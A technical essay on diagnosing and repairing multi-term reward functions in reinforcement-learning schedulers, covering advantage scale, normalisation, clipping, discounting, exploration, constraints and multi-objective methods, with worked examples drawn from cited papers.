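Policy-gradient training follows the advantage of each action. Expected returns add up, so the advantage under a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the advantages for each term:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A reward term's influence on training therefore depends on its weight times how much its advantage varies across actions. The term's average size doesn't matter, because any part that is the same for every action cancels out.

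Suppose the standard deviation of the advantage is 20 for queueing and 0.1 for energy. With a weight of 1 on each, energy influences the policy update 0.5% as much as queueing does. Raising the energy weight to 5 increases this to only 2.5%. The two have equal influence only when the energy weight is 200.

A weak response to the energy weight is correct for this reward if the 20 reflects real differences between actions, because queueing should then determine most decisions. But much of the 20 may be noise from jobs that happen to arrive later. Suppose two servers lead to the same expected queue and one of them saves 0.1 units of energy. An exact solver picks that server at any positive energy weight w, but the learner has to detect the saving in returns that vary by 20 for other reasons. After n tries of each server, the standard error of the difference in average return is 20 × √(2/n),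 which falls to the weighted saving of 0.1w when n = 80,000/w².

| Energy weight | Energy pull as a share of queueing pull | Tries of each server until the saving equals one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 80,000 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3,200 |
| 20 | 10% | 200 |
| 200 | 100% | 2 |

A good value network lowers these numbers because it predicts some of the variation in the queue.

Designers often balance terms by their ranges instead. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) trained groups of agents to send arriving jobs to servers. Their reward subtracts a queue penalty, which typically runs from 0 to 20, and an energy ratio that stays below 1. They weighted the queue penalty by 1 and the energy ratio by 20 so that both would contribute comparably. That is a sensible first guess, but it doesn't equalise how much the agents'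 choices change each term. Their cluster runs at 80% to 85% of capacity, so most servers are busy under any reasonable placement. If placement moved the ratio only between 0.50 and 0.55, the weighted energy term would change by 1, while the queue penalty could still change by 20.

Noise also grows when many agents share one reward, because each agent's return depends on what all the others did. Yang and Liu measured this in a one-step game where each agent picks a resource and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance of an agent's gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. If a reward term's effect on the gradient stayed the same size, detecting it would take about 640 times as much data in the larger game.

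To measure each reward term's pull, the designer can save the simulator's state at a typical decision, force each permitted action in turn, let the policy continue, and record the return for each term. When this is repeated with different arrivals, the average difference between actions is the real effect, and the variation between repeats is noise. If actions have a real effect on energy but the energy term's pull is small, the designer should raise its weight a hundredfold in the next training run, since a fivefold increase may have no visible effect. A clear change in the policy at the higher weight would suggest that the term's scale was the problem.

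### What normalisation cancels

Many PPO programs rescale the advantages before each update. They subtract the mean μ of the batch and divide by its standard deviation σ, which gives (A − μ)/σ. If the designer multiplies every weight by the same positive number c, the result is

(cA − cμ) / (cσ) = (A − μ) / σ

so the factor cancels. Changing the weights from (1, 5) to (10, 50) leaves these advantages as they were. Without normalisation, the change would make the reward's pull ten times stronger relative to the entropy bonus, a separate bonus that many programs add to keep the policy's choices varied. The value network still has to predict returns ten times as large, unless the program normalises those too, so the two runs may differ a little.

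Normalising the sum does nothing about an imbalance between terms. In the example above, energy still pulls 0.5% as hard as queueing after the division, because both parts shrink by the same σ. The alternative is to normalise each term before adding:

w₁(A₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂(A₂ − μ₂)/σ₂

Every term now has a spread of 1, so its pull equals its weight. With a weight of 1 on queueing and 5 on energy, energy's pull is five times that of queueing instead of 2.5% of it. Switching from watt-hours to kilowatt-hours doesn't change the pull.

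However, dividing each term by its spread σᵢ makes its effective weight wᵢ/σᵢ, which shifts as σᵢ changes during training. With both weights at 1 and spreads of 20 for queueing and 0.1 for energy, a unit of energy counts 200 times as much as a unit of queueing. If the policy improves and the queueing spread falls to 2, the ratio drops to 20, even though the weights wᵢ stay the same. Training no longer follows one fixed weighted sum, so it may produce a different schedule from the one an exact solver finds. Dividing by a small σᵢ also magnifies noise in a term that the scheduler can barely affect.

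Handling the reward terms separately also does not guarantee that every weight has an effect. Huang and colleagues trained humanoid robots with a separate advantage for each objective, and the robots' behavior hardly changed with the smoothness weight.

Advantage normalisation can make PPO more sensitive to its settings, although many practitioners assume it makes PPO easier to tune. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, NeurIPS 2024) reports over 4.3 million training runs on five simulated robots, varying two learning rates, the entropy bonus and a setting that controls how far ahead the advantage estimate looks. It measures sensitivity as the performance gap between tuning these settings separately for each robot and using the best single combination for all five. All three kinds of advantage normalisation tested raised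 the best performance but also widened this gap. With the standard version, performance rose by more than sensitivity did.

Adkins and colleagues did not vary reward weights, so their result is only indirect evidence about a retraining sweep. A sweep keeps the learning rate fixed while the reward changes, and a learning rate that works well for one set of weights may work badly for another. Normalisation does not necessarily prevent this. A useful control is to add one setting to the sweep with every weight multiplied by 10. This does not change which schedule is best, so any difference beyond the spread between seeds must come from the training process.

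### Clipped terms with no slope

Clipping can remove a term's pull altogether. Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, used PPO to divide radio spectrum between three slices of a 5G network. For the slice that needs fast responses, the reward term is

r = max(−1, min(0, (target − delay) / target))

With the 500-millisecond target, the term is 0 for a delay of 300 milliseconds, −0.5 for 750, and −1 for both 1,000 and 3,000. It is constant below 500 milliseconds and above 1,000.

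In the flat stretch below the target, cutting the delay further earns no more reward, so there is no reason for the best schedule to change. In the flat stretch above 1,000 milliseconds, a better schedule exists, but the reward doesn't rise as the policy moves towards it. Cutting the delay from 3,000 to 2,500 milliseconds earns nothing, and the term doesn't affect the policy's updates until the policy happens to reach a delay below 1,000.

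Barker and colleagues clip their terms to avoid very large gradients and to give the slices penalties of similar size. They set all three weights to 1 and suggest a much larger weight for the fast-response slice if its target must hold. But if the delay stays above 1,000 milliseconds under every action the policy tries, a weight of 10 changes the penalty from −1 to −10 for all of them. Every advantage for that term remains zero, so the weight has no effect when the slice is doing worst. The reward's throughput term avoids this problem because its penalty reaches −1 only at zero throughput, the lowest possible value.

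Some training programs also clip the total reward, and then raising a term's weight can make the policy respond to that term less. Suppose the program clips rewards to between −10 and 10, and the only term is waiting time. At a weight of 1, waits of 2 and 4 minutes give −2 and −4. At a weight of 5, they would give −10 and −20, but clipping makes both −10, so the policy can no longer learn to prefer the shorter wait.

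Clipping is easy to spot because a histogram of each term, and of the total, shows many identical values at the limit. The designer can recalculate the term from the same logs without the limit. If the unclipped values differ between actions and the clipped ones don't, clipping has removed the signal.

### Rewards that arrive late

A decision's energy use may affect the reward immediately, while its effect on waiting time appears only after many other decisions. The advantage estimates for waiting time are still correct on average, but they are noisier than those for energy. Doubling the weight on waiting time doubles that noise along with the signal.

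Scheduling requests to language models has this structure. *End-to-End Latency-Minimizing and Load-Balanced Request Scheduling for Edge LLM Inference* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scheduler that assigns each request to one of several servers every second. A request can run for several seconds while new ones join it on the same server and slow it down. The simulator applies the penalty for a request's latency only when the request finishes, but applies the penalty for uneven server load immediately.

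The LYREO method gives the scheduler the late reward earlier. A recurrent network predicts the total return from the states and actions so far, and the reward for each decision is the change in that prediction. If sending a request to a busy server lowers the prediction from −100 to −106, the scheduler immediately gets −6 for that decision. The changes add up to the last prediction minus the first, so an accurate predictor changes when the reward arrives but not which policies do well, though an inaccurate one can change both.

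Li and colleagues compared the method with an otherwise similar version of PPO without redistribution, using five seeds. Average latency settled at about 2.4 seconds with redistribution and 3.9 without. The gap widened with traffic, from about 2.3 versus 2.9 seconds with 20 users to about 3.3 versus 5.6 with 60. Busier servers take longer to finish each request, so the gap should widen if late rewards are the problem.

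In the version with redistribution, raising the latency weight from 0.05 to 2 cut latency from about 5.6 seconds to 2.1, with most of the gain by 0.5. Between 0.5 and 2, the measure of uneven load rose from about 0.008 to 0.019. The sweep covers only this version, so it doesn't show whether late rewards had been obscuring the weight's effect. The weight on uneven load adjusts automatically, rising while the imbalance exceeds a set tolerance, which may explain why the imbalance grew slowly at first.

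Simulation allows a direct test of whether the delay in the latency penalty is the cause. The simulator can run ahead to find a job's eventual latency, then apply the penalty at the moment of the decision. If the policy starts to respond to the latency weight, the delay was the cause. Training for much longer, or on larger batches, should also help, because averaging reduces noise.

### Discounting

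More data doesn't help when the discount factor γ makes a delayed penalty too small to affect the trained policy. Suppose postponing a job saves 20 points of energy now but leads to a missed deadline 100 steps later. Over the long run, postponing is a bad choice if the deadline penalty is above 20. But training maximizes the discounted return, and postponing lowers that return only if the penalty exceeds about 55 with γ = 0.99, or about 3,400 with γ = 0.95. A designer who raised the deadline weight from 10 to 1,000 at γ = 0.95 would see no change in the trained policy, although the best long-run schedule changes at 20.

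In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management*, Yang, Yang and Shen (2025) point out that network operators care about long-term average performance, while standard training discounts future rewards. They trained soft actor-critic to divide spectrum between three slices. The reward was throughput minus 4 times the share of late packets, and it stayed the same as they varied the discount factor γ. The middle column of the table is calculated from γ.

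| γ | Value left in a reward 50 steps away | Total reward over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 10.53 ± 1.25 |
| 0.93 | 2.7% | 13.24 ± 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 14.20 ± 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 15.67 ± 0.37 |

With the same reward and weights, the policy trained at γ = 0.99 scored almost 50% higher than the one trained at 0.90. Training with γ = 1 looked promising early on but then became unstable. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the discount another way, using an algorithm that estimates the average reward per step and subtracts it from each reward. The value network then predicts only how far future rewards will exceed or fall short of the average. This version beat the one with γ = 0.99 by 15%, though it added another learning rate that needed careful tuning.

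These experiments measure total reward rather than the response to weights, but they show that a common discount factor such as γ = 0.95 can be too low for a scheduling problem. The designer can check this before training by finding the typical number of steps between a decision and its effect on each reward term, then raising γ to that power. If waiting time keeps 8% of its value after discounting and energy keeps 100%, waiting time counts about 12 times less relative to energy than the written weights imply. Retraining at a higher γ, with everything else fixed, tests whether discounting explains why the policy did not respond to the weights.

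### Settling on a simple rule too early

A policy can also stop exploring before it has learned how the reward terms trade off. Yang and Liu saw this when they trained MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, on a cluster of five servers. They tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices and is about 1.61 when all five servers are equally likely. In one run the entropy fell from 1.59 to 0.26, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.3 servers. Runs like this settled on a nearly fixed, poor choice within 50 to 70 episodes and did not recover.

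Yang and Liu blame the failure on noisy advantages and the number of updates, not the reward weights. With thousands of updates per episode, the policy kept adjusting to noise until its choices had almost no variety. Cutting the updates to 40 kept the choices varied, but the value network then learned too little to give useful advantages. A larger entropy bonus outweighed the reward. They varied several settings over about 20 runs and found no combination that worked.

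Another comparison confirms that much better policies existed. With simpler networks and ten servers, the best MAPPO policies averaged −29.40. Yang and Liu's method, which adds a training signal from a model of efficient server loads, reached −9.69 on the same reward. With two servers, the methods performed about equally well. Yang and Liu had less reason to make MAPPO succeed because they were proposing the rival method, but they trained MAPPO for two and a half times as many episodes.

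A policy that sends nearly every job to one server gathers almost no data about the others. Changing the reward weights then does little to help, because the policy rarely tries the actions that would earn more reward under the new weights. The typical sign is policy entropy that collapses early, often with runs from different seeds settling on different simple rules.

To test for this failure, the designer can start training from a policy that does well at the new weights, such as one trained to imitate a suitable hand-written rule. If training keeps the new behaviour and that behaviour scores higher, the earlier runs had failed to find it. If training returns to the old behaviour, exploration was probably not the main problem, and the designer should recheck scale, clipping and discounting.

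### Penalties that discourage trying

A heavy penalty can cause a similar failure, because an untrained policy incurs it far more often than a competent one would. Suppose a scheduler gets 1 point for each job it accepts and loses 100 whenever a machine overloads. An untrained policy overloads a machine on 5% of the jobs it accepts, so each accepted job earns 1 − 5 = −4 on average, and the policy learns to reject everything. A competent policy would overload a machine on only 0.1% of jobs and earn 0.9 per job. Raising the reward for an accepted job from 1 to 3 only raises the untrained policy's average to −2, so it still learns to reject everything.

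MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues found this problem in a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course (*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). An untrained robot is much more likely to fall than to make progress, and early in training the robot often stood still. The researchers started the weight on the penalty for falling at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress early in training than robots trained with a constant weight.

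In the previous section, doing nothing was the best policy for the car in the valley under the chosen weights, but the robot here eventually learned to walk even with the constant weight. We can tell the two situations apart with the same check, which compares the scores of the do-nothing policy and a competent hand-written rule. If the rule scores higher and training still ends in inaction, the penalty has probably stopped exploration.

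### Observations that leave out the trade-off

A policy can't act on a trade-off if its observations omit what the trade-off depends on. Suppose electricity at each of two data centres causes either 0.2 or 0.6 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, with equal probability, and the scheduler's observations don't include which. The expected figure is 0.4 kg at both sites, so the carbon weight acts only as a second weight on electricity use. A scheduler given the actual figures would pick the cleaner site and average 0.3 kg. No carbon weight can produce that behaviour without the information, so it matters that Lee and colleagues removed carbon data together with the carbon penalty.

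Simplifying a large problem can also keep training from finding the best schedule, in a way that is harder to notice. With 200 or more servers, Yang and Liu grouped the servers by processor and memory capacity and replaced each server's state with a summary of each group. The agents pick a group, and a fixed rule then picks the fullest server in it that has room. Three of the server types have the same nominal capacity but processor efficiencies of 0.70, 0.95 and 1.06, so one group can contain all three. The agents see only the group's average efficiency, and the fixed rule ignores efficiency. A higher energy weight could therefore shift jobs between groups but couldn't steer them to the more efficient servers within a group.

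MacGlashan and colleagues found that a simulated moon lander was missing an observation. After touchdown, the simulator waited many steps before giving the landing reward, and the observations stayed constant during that wait. The network therefore could not infer how close the reward was, and its predictions for that term barely changed. Adding an observation for the time since the lander stopped moving improved the predictions.

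The designer of a scheduler can train two simple models to predict the return for each reward term, one from the policy's observations and one from the simulator's full state. If the full-state model is much more accurate for one term, the observations probably lack something that term depends on. The designer can then add the missing quantity and retrain. A much larger weight or longer training might fix a problem of scale, but neither would fix missing observations.

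### One value for each reward term

MacGlashan and colleagues found both of these problems with value-function decomposition. An ordinary Q-function predicts the total discounted reward that will follow an action if the policy then continues as usual. Their version predicts a separate total for each reward term, and the weighted sum gives back the ordinary prediction:

Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ

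Training still improves the policy on the sum, but the designer can now see how each term contributes to a decision, such as whether to send a job to a fast server or an efficient one.

| Server | Predicted waiting term | Predicted energy term | Total, energy weight 1 | Total, energy weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −30 | −200 | −230 | −1,030 |
| Efficient | −34 | −199 | −233 | −1,029 |

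Energy makes up most of the total at either weight. But at an energy weight of 1, the efficient server is better by only 1 point on energy, while the fast server is better by 4 points on waiting, so the fast server is the better choice overall. The choice switches at an energy weight of 4.

For continuous actions, such as charging power, MacGlashan and colleagues define a term's influence as the change in the policy's next improvement step when they leave that term out. Apart from a constant, this equals the term's weight times the slope of its Q-function with respect to the action. A term therefore has little influence if its value hardly depends on the action, even when that value is large. In the moon lander, several terms never had much influence during training, so a designer might have removed them or given them more weight.

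The separate predictions also help distinguish causes. Accurate predictions with little influence suggest a problem of scale. Predictions that don't match the rewards that follow suggest missing information or a poorly trained value network. In the walking robot, the penalty for falling had most of the influence early in training, while the predicted reward for progress stayed near zero, which suggested that the problem was exploration.

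Learning several predictions is harder than learning one. A simple version performed worse than ordinary soft actor-critic, and matched it over eight control tasks only after two changes to the training method. The predictions assume that the current policy continues, so the switching weight of 4 in the table applies to one decision and doesn't show what a retrained policy would do. PPO usually has no Q-function, but its value network can have one output per reward term, which gives a separate advantage for each. The tests used robots and landers, so how well influence works for scheduling is still unknown.

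### Checks from cheapest to dearest

Several of these causes can occur together, and fixing one may expose another. The following order puts off retraining for as long as possible.

1. Read the existing logs. Look for values piled up at clipping limits and an early fall in entropy, and calculate how much of each term's value survives discounting. This takes minutes.
2. Rescore all the trained policies and hand-written rules at every weight setting, including the policy that does nothing. A policy that loses at its own weights confirms that training fell short.
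3. Force different actions from saved simulator states and measure the effect and the noise for each term. This takes simulation time but no training.
4. Predict each term from the observations and from the full state. A large gap for one term suggests missing information.
5. Retrain with one change at a time, chosen from the earlier results. The candidates are a weight 100 times larger, a higher γ, immediate payment of late rewards, a starting policy that already suits the new weights, and an extra observation. One run of each is enough to look for a large effect, but a small one needs several seeds.
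6. Retrain with a separate value for each term if the cause is still unclear. This means changing the training program as well as repeating the runs.

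## How to design or repair a reward so that the policy follows it

The easiest repairs come before training, when the designer can check that the reward ranks known outcomes in the right order. Later repairs change how the reward combines its terms or how the algorithm uses them. If none of these works, it may be better to give the learned policy less to decide.

### Calibrating the reward before training

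In *K8S Power Irrigation*, Bellal, Lahlou and colleagues (2026) chose their reward weights from measurements before training. Their controller, K8SPI, sets processor frequencies on a server that runs small services under Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs on clusters. It controls the frequency of each service's own core and of the cache and memory controllers that all the cores share. Higher frequencies reduce latency but use more power, so the aim is the lowest-power setting at which every service meets its latency target.

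K8SPI uses two policies in turn, one for large changes and one for small ones. Leaving out some small tolerances and a penalty for slowing down a service that is already late, the second policy's reward is

R = 1 − |g| + w₁(1 − a₁) + w₂(1 − a₂) if the service meets its target

R = −(2 + g) if it doesn't

where g is the gap between latency and target as a fraction of the target. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the core and shared frequencies, rescaled to run from 0 at the lowest setting to 2 at the highest.

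Bellal and colleagues measured latency and power at many combinations of the two frequencies, for several services and loads. For each service and load, they found the lowest-power combination that met the target, then plotted the reward over the combinations for three pairs of weights: (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (1, 2). With the two smaller pairs, the reward was fairly flat once the service met its target, so lowering the frequencies further would have increased the reward only slightly. With (1, 2), the reward peaked clearly at the lowest-power combination that met the target, and they trained with that pair.

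Measurement takes the most time. In steps of 0.2 GHz, the two frequency ranges give 63 combinations, and measuring each one for five minutes takes more than five hours for one service at one load. After that, testing another set of weights takes seconds.

A calibration can still miss a problem if it leaves out difficult cases. By the formula above, with weights of (1, 2), a service that needs both frequencies at maximum to hit its target exactly gets 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. A service that misses its target by 10% gets −2.1, whatever its frequencies. For services that need full speed, the reward is therefore almost the same whether they meet the target or miss it by 10%. With weights of (0.1, 0.2), the two rewards would be 0.7 and −2.1. Larger weights on power strengthen the incentive to save it, but they also reduce how much reward the policy loses by missing the target under heavy load, so the calibration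 should include the heaviest load the hardware can handle.

In tests, K8SPI used 23% to 30% less power than a server at maximum frequency and kept latency violations below 2% to 3%. Bellal and colleagues didn't train policies with the other two pairs of weights, so these results don't show how much the calibration helped. They did train a single policy with an equivalent reward and the same weights, but it saved only about 20% and, on one service, missed the latency target every time, by 58% on average. The single policy could make only three adjustments per load level, while K8SPI could make six smaller ones, so the comparison wasn't quite even. Still, it shows that a reward can be highest at the right point without the trained policy reaching that point.

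### Putting the terms on one scale

Calibration is harder when the terms have different units. Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues (2025), in *DCcluster-Opt*, provide a simulator in which a scheduler assigns computing tasks to data centres around the world, or defers them, every 15 minutes. Its reward has the form

r = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

where each x is a measured quantity, such as energy cost, carbon emissions or broken service promises. Users choose the terms and weights in a configuration file. Because each quantity passes through a function f before the weight applies, f is a natural place to convert the units.

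One sensible conversion is to divide each quantity by its range across several hand-written rules. Suppose that, on the same traces, the rules produce costs of $900 to $1,100 a day and carbon dioxide emissions of 4,000 to 6,000 kg. Dividing cost by 200 and carbon by 2,000 makes one unit of either term equal to its full range across the rules, so a weight of 1 on each is a reasonable starting point.

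These weights still imply a price for carbon. With equal weights, $200 counts the same as 2,000 kg, which is $100 a tonne. If the company values carbon at $50 a tonne, the carbon weight should drop from 1 to 0.5. Working out the price is useful because people may find it easier to choose between $50 and $100 a tonne than between weights of 0.5 and 1.

The divisors should stay fixed during training, because dividing by a running estimate of the spread would change the effective weights. A fixed divisor keeps the penalty per unit of carbon the same, even if the load doubles and the ranges change. But it can't equalise the terms' influence on individual decisions, so a noisy term may still need the other repairs.

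### Limits instead of penalties

Some reward terms stand in for requirements. If at most 5% of jobs may finish late, a fixed penalty for lateness meets that limit only by luck. Too small a weight lets through too many late jobs, and too large a weight wastes energy on punctuality that nobody asked for. The designer can state the requirement directly:

minimise E(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

where E(π) is policy π's average energy use, D(π) is its percentage of late jobs and d is the limit. The usual way to train on this problem combines the two parts into a Lagrangian,

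L(π, λ) = E(π) + λ(D(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is called a multiplier. Training updates the policy to reduce L, then updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 5%, λ is 2 and η is 0.5. If 8% of jobs are late, λ rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so lateness counts for more in the next policy update. If that brings lateness down to 4%, λ falls to 3.

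At any given moment λd is a constant, so the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 1 on energy and λ on lateness. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda et al., 2026) makes the same point about constrained methods in general, describing the Lagrangian as linear scalarisation with weights that adjust during training. The designer no longer has to guess the weight. If a schedule breaks the limit but stays best over a wide range of weights, λ keeps rising until it leaves that range, whereas a designer who doubled the weight once and saw no change might have given up.

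A constraint also has the same weaknesses as a weighted sum. In the earlier example, policy B had an average wait of 14 minutes and used 80 kWh, C had 30 minutes and 70 kWh, and D had 22 minutes and 76 kWh. With a limit of 25 minutes, D is the best single policy of the three, but training does not lead to D at any value of λ. When λ is below 0.625 kWh per minute, training leads to C, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Above 0.625, training leads to B, which is well within the limit, so λ falls again. Running B 31% of the time and C 69% would average 25 minutes and about 73 kWh, which is better than D. But if the designer saves only the final policy, it could be C, which breaks the limit every day. It is safer to test several late checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) against the limit, or to keep both policies and alternate between them.

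If the step size η is too small, the policy breaks the limit for most of training, and if it is too large, the reward changes faster than the policy can follow. There's no general rule for choosing it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that change during training and describes the relation between the speed of change and the stability of learning as unresolved.

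The language-model request scheduler from the previous section has a self-adjusting weight like this on uneven server load. The imbalance still grew when its designers raised the latency weight, which is reasonable if the imbalance had room to grow before reaching the tolerance. K8SPI's designers also formulated a constrained problem, minimising power subject to a latency limit for every service. But they trained on the fixed reward above, so training would not have raised the penalty if violations had stayed high.

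A limit on an average can hide unfairness, since the 5% of jobs that finish late could all belong to one user. A separate limit and multiplier for each user would prevent this but add more numbers to adjust. Because the multiplier rises only after a violation, the policy will break the limit during training and perhaps afterwards. An action mask is more reliable for a requirement that must never be violated.

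### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose the limit on the average wait is 8 minutes and the fastest policy, A, averages 10. Every update then raises λ by 2η. With η = 0.01, λ reaches 20 after 1,000 updates and keeps rising. The policy stops changing much earlier, because A is the best of the four policies once λ passes 5. Further increases only make the rewards larger, which makes them harder for the value network to predict and makes the energy term small relative to the wait term.

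A high multiplier also takes time to come down. If traffic eases and the average wait falls to 7 minutes, λ drops by only 0.01 per update, so it needs 2,000 updates to fall from 20 to zero. For most of that time, the policy uses far too much energy to keep waits short. Capping λ limits the damage, but at the cap the multiplier acts as a fixed penalty.

When a multiplier is still rising at the end of training, either the limit is impossible to meet or training hasn't found a policy that meets it. If a hand-written rule meets the limit on the same traces, the limit is possible.

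K8SPI handles impossible targets more simply. If both frequencies are already at maximum and the service is still late, the controller treats the latency gap as zero. This avoids penalising the policy for something it can't change, but it makes an overloaded server look exactly on target. Anyone monitoring the system needs to look at the raw latency instead of the reward.

### Strict priorities

An operator may want to avoid missed deadlines first and save energy only when that causes no extra misses. This is a lexicographic preference, named after the way a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, explain that fixed weights can't guarantee this ordering because any pair of weights sets a finite exchange rate between the two objectives. If a missed deadline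 subtracts 100 points from the reward and schedules differ by at most 80 points of energy, the scheduler never gains by missing a deadline to save energy. On a day with twice as much work, the schedules might differ by 160 points, and a scheduler with the same weights would miss a deadline to save that much energy.

Jia and How worked with robots and used a multiplier that adjusts at every step. Let ∇g be the gradient of the high-priority cost and ∇f that of the low-priority one. The method moves against the direction

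∇f + λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|²)

and φ is the rate at which the high-priority cost must fall. It is zero when that cost is zero. If reducing f already reduces g fast enough, λ is zero and the method simply follows ∇f. Otherwise λ is just large enough to make g fall at the required rate. For example, if ∇f = (2, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1) and φ = 1, then λ = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and the direction is (0.5, 1.5).

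The method also generates several candidate movements, keeps those whose high-priority cost is within a tolerance of the lowest, and picks among them by the next cost. On a delivery task where robots had to avoid impassable ground and, if possible, lawns, the combined method followed the preferences better than tuned weighted sums did. On a manipulation task where the costs had similar ranges every time, it only matched a well-tuned fixed weight, which should keep the priorities in the right order under those conditions. Its advantage on that kind of task was that it worked over a wider range of settings.

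They applied all this to finished policies without changing their networks, so it isn't evidence about training a scheduler. But you can easily use the filter to choose among candidate schedules or saved policies. The result depends heavily on the tolerance. Suppose we filter the four policies from before by waiting time first and energy second. With no tolerance, the filter picks A, because no other policy matches its 10 minutes. With a tolerance of 5 minutes it picks B, and with 12 minutes it picks D, the compromise that no weighted sum can select. D has to be among the candidates, though, and ordinary training on a weighted sum is unlikely to produce it.

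A designer can put meeting deadlines ahead of saving energy by training in two stages. The first stage trains a policy only to avoid missed deadlines and records the lowest miss rate it reaches. The second stage trains a policy to reduce energy use, with a limit on missed deadlines just above that rate. This takes at least two training runs, and if the first stage doesn't get the miss rate as low as possible, the limit in the second will be too loose.

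### Limiting each objective's influence on the update

An older method sets how far each objective may move the policy at every update. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, called it MO-MPO. For each objective k, the algorithm works out an improved set of action probabilities,

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

where π is the current policy and Qₖ is the predicted return for that objective. The designer chooses a limit εₖ on how far qₖ may differ from π, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The algorithm finds the ηₖ that respects this limit, and then trains the policy to match all the qₖ together.

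Suppose the policy picks a fast server and an efficient one with equal probability. The fast server is better by 20 on queueing, and the efficient one is better by 0.1 on energy. With a limit of 0.02 for each objective, the queueing update alone would move the probabilities to about 60% fast and 40% efficient, and the energy update alone would move them to about 40% and 60%. These average to 50% each, so the policy doesn't change. Raising the energy limit to 0.04 moves the energy update to about 36% fast and 64% efficient, which raises the efficient server's average probability to 52%. Recording energy in different units changes ηₖ by the same factor as the energy values, so the probabilities stay the same.

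This solves the problem of scale, and unlike a constraint, it doesn't require the designer to know in advance what wait or energy use is achievable. But it also ignores how much is at stake, so in the example a trivial energy saving has as much influence as a long queue. The settings are also harder to explain to an operator because there is no exchange rate like the $50 a tonne above. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on robots, where it beat weighted sums on several tasks.

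### Priorities that change in use

When an operator's priorities change often, a preference-conditioned policy avoids retraining for each change. The common failure is that the network learns one compromise and uses it for every set of weights.

Ambadkar and colleagues designed a version of PPO called D³PO to prevent this. It estimates value separately for each objective and makes two further changes to training. One is that it clips each objective separately before applying the weights. Suppose an action has an advantage of +6 for waiting and −5 for energy, each with a weight of 0.5, for a total of +0.5. If recent updates have already made the action 30% more probable, ordinary PPO stops adjusting it, because the total is positive and the change is past the 20% limit. In D³PO, the waiting term stops pushing the probability up, but the energy term still pushes it down, so the probability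 moves back towards the limit.

The other change is a penalty on behaving the same way under different weights. For each set of weights w, the algorithm creates a slightly different set w′ and adds

(KL(π(·|s, w), π(·|s, w′)) − α|w − w′|)²

to the loss. This is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights.

Ambadkar and colleagues report that adding the objectives together first cancels up to 65% of the advantages' total size. This is less serious than it sounds, because the weighted sum should be small when a gain on one objective nearly balances a loss on another, and by their own analysis the order of operations makes no difference until clipping takes effect. Removing each change in turn gives better evidence. The table shows hypervolume, in units of 100,000, for three simulated robots with two objectives each.

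| Version | Humanoid | One-legged hopper | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D³PO | 3.76 | 1.30 | 1.91 |
| Weights applied before clipping | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.53 |
| No penalty for identical behaviour | 2.32 | 1.22 | 1.86 |

Both reduced versions collapsed to a single outcome on the humanoid, while the effects were smaller on the other two robots. The test closest to scheduling was a building-control problem with nine objectives, where D³PO's hypervolume was 22% higher than the next best method's. Hypervolume multiplies the objectives together, so a 2.2% improvement on each would produce the same gain. Expected utility rose by less than 2%.

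The penalty for identical behaviour also does not depend on whether the policy changes in the right direction. It is just as small for a policy that saves energy when the operator asks for speed as for one that responds correctly, so the finished policy still needs the controllability test from the second section.

If the operator needs only two or three sets of priorities, it may be simpler to train a separate policy for each and switch between them. *MetaPilot* proposes a learned controller for supercomputers that adapts the scheduling objectives as the workload and system state change. According to the paper, most schedulers, learned or not, use a fixed combination of objectives, although the balance between high utilisation and short waits may need to shift with demand. But such a controller needs its own objective, which must define when utilisation matters more than short waits. A hand-written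 rule for switching, such as "favour short waits when more than 200 jobs are queueing", is cruder but easier to check.

The designer could also replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear formula, which can select compromises like D. For example, the designer could convert wait and energy to scores between 0 (the best of the four policies) and 1 (the worst), multiply the energy score by 3, and minimise the larger of the two. D scores 0.6, B and C score 1, and A scores 3. Ambadkar and colleagues warn that nonlinear formulas can lose information and make training unstable when objectives conflict, but they don't test this. The concern is plausible because only the larger score affects the result. Once training lowers that score below the other, the direction of learning changes abruptly. A total like this also can't be split into a separate reward for each step, which PPO's value estimates rely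 on.

### Searching over rewards

Most designers revise rewards by hand. They train a policy, look at what it does, edit the reward and try again. Automated methods run the same loop, and in recent ones a language model writes the reward as a short program. Formally, the search looks for the reward R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, and F is a separate measure of how well that policy does the job. R can differ a great deal from F. A reward that gives partial credit for progress, for instance, may train a better policy than the final measure would.

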